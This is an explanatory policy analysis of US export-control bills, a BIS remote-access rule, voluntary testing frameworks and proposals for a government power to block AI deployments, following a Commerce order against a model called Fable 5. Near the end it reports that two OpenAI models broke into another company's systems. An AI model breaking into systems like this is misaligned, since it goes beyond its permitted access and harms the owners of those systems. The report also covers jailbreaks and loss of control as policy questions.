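The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the June 12 letter. The bill's text in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let Commerce require licenses for remote access as well as for exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

Remote access would mean a foreign person's access to "an item subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. That would cover a developer in Vancouver who uses Fable 5 on a server in Oregon. It would also cover the French student in Boston, because the user doesn't have to be abroad.

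For access to count, the Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The definition doesn't require the Secretary to consult other departments, publish evidence or show that anyone has misused the item, so Lutnick could presumably have made that finding about Fable 5 in one sentence.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, has the same name but is far narrower.

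| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
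| Finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiration | None | After ten years |

A bill may cover hosted models or only rented chips, depending on the type of service it names. The Senate bill covers "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent processors and storage to run their own programs. A chatbot is normally "software as a service", in which the provider runs the program and the customer uses it.

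*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the House text appears to cover software services and so could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. The law firm Baker McKenzie also reads the text as covering both kinds of service, but thinks the required finding may leave some of them unaffected.

The Senate bill wouldn't cover a Canadian hospital's use of Fable 5, or even a Chinese company's, because a chatbot subscription isn't rented infrastructure and the control list no longer has an entry for AI models. The bill lists access to "capabilities primarily designed for offensive cyberspace operations" as an example of a serious risk. That sounds a little like Mythos 5, but an example can't widen the bill's definition.

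IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms on which customers "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model, because a Chinese company can train on one without renting bare machines. The word "operate" could also cover a Chinese company that sends prompts to an American model through a cloud platform, since the company is arguably operating the model and the chips that run it are on the control list. Senators who want to regulate only chips would need to exclude that reading.

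### What the bills would do to letters

Both bills would amend paragraph (a)(15) of section 4813, ECRA's general basis for is-informed letters, to include remote access. Commerce could then write to a single company to stop remote access and cite a statute that mentions it. Under the House bill, Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but not about letters. Neither bill would change ECRA's exemption from the APA.

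Even so, the House bill wouldn't have fixed all the legal problems with the June 12 letter. Neither bill amends section 4817, the emerging-technology provision Lutnick cited, and section 744.22 would cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers until BIS rewrote it. Latham & Watkins expects BIS would have to issue regulations specifying which items and users need a license.

The House bill would also extend ECRA's protection for informational materials to remote access, so Legion could still have argued that the law protected Fable 5's answers. The bill would settle the argument over the word "export", but not whether the government may restrict information.

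The bill may well not become law. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current version went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has S. 3519. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed both bills on June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline. S. 3519 was still in committee when IAPS wrote about it after the June letter. Any bill the Senate hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

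### Does the bill show that BIS lacked the power?

Critics of the June 12 letter can point out that Congress wouldn't need to give BIS a power it already had. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" under current law. Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate bill with Ron Wyden, said in a statement that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use American chips remotely to train AI models (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

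The House bill lists remote access in a separate paragraph from exports and adds the phrase throughout ECRA, which supports the view that "export" does not already include it.

Commerce can reply that the bill only removes doubt about its existing authority. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said that current laws don't "explicitly cover" remote access, which is a weaker claim than Lawler's. IAPS likewise writes that the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS warned companies in 2025 that they might need a license to provide access to advanced chips for training AI models if doing so could help military intelligence or weapons programs in China and other arms-embargoed countries. So BIS had claimed some power over remote access before June 2026, though only for certain dangerous uses.

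A court would probably give the bill little weight either way. One chamber's vote in 2026 doesn't change a 2018 law and is poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. The speakers were also thinking about chips in data centers, not a foreigner asking a chatbot a question.

Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill inaccurately when he told the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is the Senate's definition, but the bill before the House also covered Canadians.

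The debate is better evidence of what people believed. Members of both parties assumed that ordinary remote use fell outside export controls, as BIS had told companies since 2009. That would help a company argue that Commerce's new reading was an unfair surprise, though BIS's published opinions are stronger evidence.

### What BIS has done since July

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) main step since the Fable 5 episode has been its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the bureau that sent the June letter wasn't fully in charge of the policy that followed.

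The rule shows that the government can write precise controls on remote access when it takes the time. It requires a license for a data center's chips once the center provides more than a specified amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed places. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that Anthropic faced. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

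BIS named five countries where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to these countries, unless the chips are going to American companies or their subsidiaries and the exporter meets reporting requirements. In June, Lutnick had cited the same kind of risk to justify a worldwide requirement.

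In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "closing dangerous export control loopholes". The law firm Morrison Foerster was more wary, describing some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deals as "contestable". BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

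The rule doesn't regulate the use of American AI models. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows, without entirely overturning, BIS's old position on remote access, which protects someone using a program on an American server.

The rule also deleted entry 4E091, which covered the weights of advanced closed models. To restrict a model now, BIS would have to write a new entry, perhaps in its temporary 0Y521 category, or send another letter. No second letter about an AI model seems to have become public, but there could have been one, since BIS keeps these letters private.

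### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

For new models, the administration's official alternative to one-off letters is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the June 12 letter. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

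A developer that joins the voluntary framework can give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the company then decide which "trusted partners" should get early access. Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners" on June 26 for the organizations that could regain access to Mythos 5.

The 60 days ended on August 1 without a publicly confirmed framework, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The benchmarks are classified, so the agencies might have finished them in private, but developers can't plan around a threshold they haven't seen.

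On September 29, the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

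Outside auditors could eventually supply the kind of independent evidence that nobody published in June. But a company's commitments don't limit Commerce's powers under ECRA, so Commerce could still send a letter to a company that had kept all of them.

Kessler told the House committee in July about the "tools at our disposal" for companies that stay outside the voluntary framework. That warning makes the framework sound less voluntary, and Spencer Fane's lawyers call it coercive in practice. They have a point, though a government can reasonably offer a cooperative route while keeping its legal powers in reserve. The problem is that nobody outside the government knows when it would use those powers.

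The warning also doesn't match what happened to Anthropic, which had reportedly received officials' approval before it released Fable 5. The framework didn't exist at the time, so Anthropic can't have violated it. Still, other developers could conclude that early cooperation offers little protection. Kessler told the committee to expect more rules on frontier releases, according to S&P Global.

### The senators' letter of August 3

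Five senators asked the administration on August 3 to explain its policy on restricting advanced models. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, among others. All five senators are Democrats, although Spencer Fane calls the letter bipartisan.

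The senators asked what standards determine when a model is risky enough to restrict, which agencies decide, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about this distinction. The senators wanted a general policy, whereas the four House members who wrote in June had asked mostly about one order.

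Coons is also a sponsor of S. 3519. Wanting BIS to have more power over rented chips is compatible with wanting clearer limits on its power over models.

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, by September 2. The government's later public steps don't provide that answer. The November rule has a standard for data centers but none for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and the accord's standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January.

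### Proposals for a power to block a model

MeriTalk reports that the Congressional Research Service has set out three options for Congress in the government's disputes with Anthropic: more oversight, new legislation, or waiting for the courts. Waiting for the courts wouldn't settle much about Commerce, because Legion dropped its case and Anthropic's own lawsuits are about the Pentagon. The bills MeriTalk lists, from Schiff, Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin, mainly concern how the military uses AI.

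Anthropic made the best-known proposal for a new power on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law that would let governments "block or deter" dangerous deployments. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, so the testing would cover smaller models too.

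Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Amodei would limit the blocking power to four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and development. The government could act only after considering an outside assessment. On June 12, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but complained that Lutnick's order hadn't followed a process "grounded in technical facts".

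OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that OpenAI's evaluator can't block a deployment. The paper compares Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. It also warns that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessing, doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's plan has the same problem, and mistakes under it would matter more because a failed test could take a product off the market.

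Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* starts from the shutdown and proposes a process based on how companies already handle software flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair the safeguard. If the repair failed, officials could first restrict the specific behavior or limit who has access to the model. A full shutdown would be the last resort, except where there was a credible risk of catastrophe.

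| | June 12 letter | Anthropic's proposal | Maldonado's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A severe risk that the developer has failed to fix |
| Who decides | Commerce | The government, after outside testing | The government, in graded steps |
| Evidence | None published | A third-party assessment | Proof that the ability isn't already available elsewhere |
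| Deadlines and appeal | No end date, appeal only within BIS | Safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions | Written notice, set timelines and an appeal |

Under Maldonado's rule on evidence, the government couldn't have restricted Fable 5 if weaker public models could do the same work, as Anthropic said they could. The rule makes sense, because a ban achieves nothing if attackers can switch to another product. But whether another model offers the same ability is usually a matter of degree. A free model might need a week of expert effort to find a flaw that Fable 5 could find in an hour. Congress would have to define how much extra help justifies a restriction.

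The repair period is also risky, because the model stays online while others may be looking for the same bypass. Maldonado's exception for catastrophes covers the worst cases, but it would also become the main point of dispute, because officials in June would surely have invoked it.

Anthropic's plan depends on testing, mostly before release, which probably wouldn't have prevented the June dispute because officials had already tested Fable 5 when the bypass turned up. The power to reverse a deployment, which Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes as part of Amodei's proposal, is more relevant. Officials would need evidence faster for a reversal than for a release, so the law would have to specify what they may do while the assessors are still working.

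In Congress, the closest thing to a general framework is a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on their models and would provide for independent verification. Spencer Fane's summary of the draft mentions no power to block a release. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. Anthropic might object to this, since it opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposal.

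Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, questions the focus on releases. She told Axios that companies can misuse unreleased models internally or lose them to adversaries, and suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI's accident in July supports the suggestion, because one of the two models that broke into another company's systems was an unreleased research prototype, and a power to block deployments wouldn't have applied to it.
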